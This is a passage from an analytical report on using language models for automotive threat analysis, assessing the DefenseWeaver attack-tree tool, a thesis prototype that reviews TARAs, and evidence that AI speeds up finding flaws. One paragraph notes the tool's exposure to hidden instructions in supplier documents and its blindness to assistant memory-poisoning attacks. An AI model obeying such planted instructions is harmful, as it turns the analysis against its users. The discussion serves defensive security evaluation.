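In Yang and colleagues' detailed scores, DefenseWeaver's trees were more repetitive than the experts' in three of the six cases, which contradicts their claim that it equalled or beat the experts on every criterion in all six. The repetition is a small flaw given the large gains in detail and fit. A more serious limitation is that the scores mainly concern the trees. Reviewers considered the ratings only as part of "sound logic", and the study doesn't compare DefenseWeaver's feasibility ratings with the effort the real attacks took.

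The time saving of nearly 99% applies to only part of a TARA. Users still have to supply the threat scenarios, and someone has to describe the system and check the result. Even so, companies including Xiaomi and the supplier UAES have used DefenseWeaver to generate more than 8,200 attack trees. In one analysis of 101 threat scenarios, 37 had a risk of 3 or more, the level at which Yang and colleagues recommend a penetration test. Faster analysis could give testers more work.

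DefenseWeaver would need changes before it could assess agents. Its search excludes routes that return to the same component, which makes sense for an ECU that an attacker already controls, but it would miss an attack in which an assistant saves false information and reads it again later. DefenseWeaver also depends on a language model, so it could be exposed to hidden instructions in a supplier's documents. Yang and colleagues mention defences against prompt injection but report no tests of them.

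Language models can also review a finished TARA. *LLM-Assisted TARA*, a thesis in the University of Gothenburg's archive, presents a prototype that does this. It uses fixed rules to check whether the document is complete and its parts link up correctly, and a language model to explain the findings and look for inconsistencies in meaning. Over several rounds of improvement, the prototype's agreement with experts rose from 51.9% to 74.1%, and the accuracy of its verdicts from 70.4% to 88.9%. All four percentages could come from a set of just 27 judgements, so they may be quite imprecise.

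Experts still had to judge anything that depended on the particular project, the system's architecture or evidence missing from the file. A fixed rule could have caught Abuabed and colleagues' scoring error, where the recorded impact didn't match its own inputs. But such a rule can't determine whether a chip would resist an attacker for six months unless the file includes the test results.

### Is AI making attacks easier?

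The UK AI Security Institute's test on a hardened network suggests that AI can replace some of the human expertise that older attack-potential ratings assume. DefenseWeaver gives a more modest example from cars. GPT-4, a model from 2023, took less than half a minute on average to draft an attack tree, and testers later confirmed several of the attacks. But the carmakers had supplied detailed system descriptions, which an outsider would have had to obtain first, and skilled people carried out the attacks.

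AI may also weaken protections that many ratings depend on. In the December 2026 *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, the two companies announced that their models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms. According to the Jerusalem Post, the US government assessed that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat". A carmaker can't yet tell which ratings to change, but it can list the ones that depend on cryptography. Annex 5 already requires it to consider algorithms that will soon be outdated.

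*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (Clubic, November 2026) reports more than 100,000 known software flaws by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%.

These figures suggest that flaws have become easier to find, which matters because the attack-potential approach counts the time spent finding a weakness as part of elapsed time. They don't show that a typical flaw has become easier to exploit, and they don't measure how much time or skill any attack took. They also cover software in general rather than cars or agents. The total therefore doesn't justify raising every feasibility rating by a level.

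But if the total number of reported flaws has doubled and the share that attackers exploit hasn't changed, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled, to about 1,400. Security teams also have twice as many reports to compare with the parts in their products. They could save time by revising a rating only after attackers exploit a flaw, but for about one flaw in 70 the revision would come too late.
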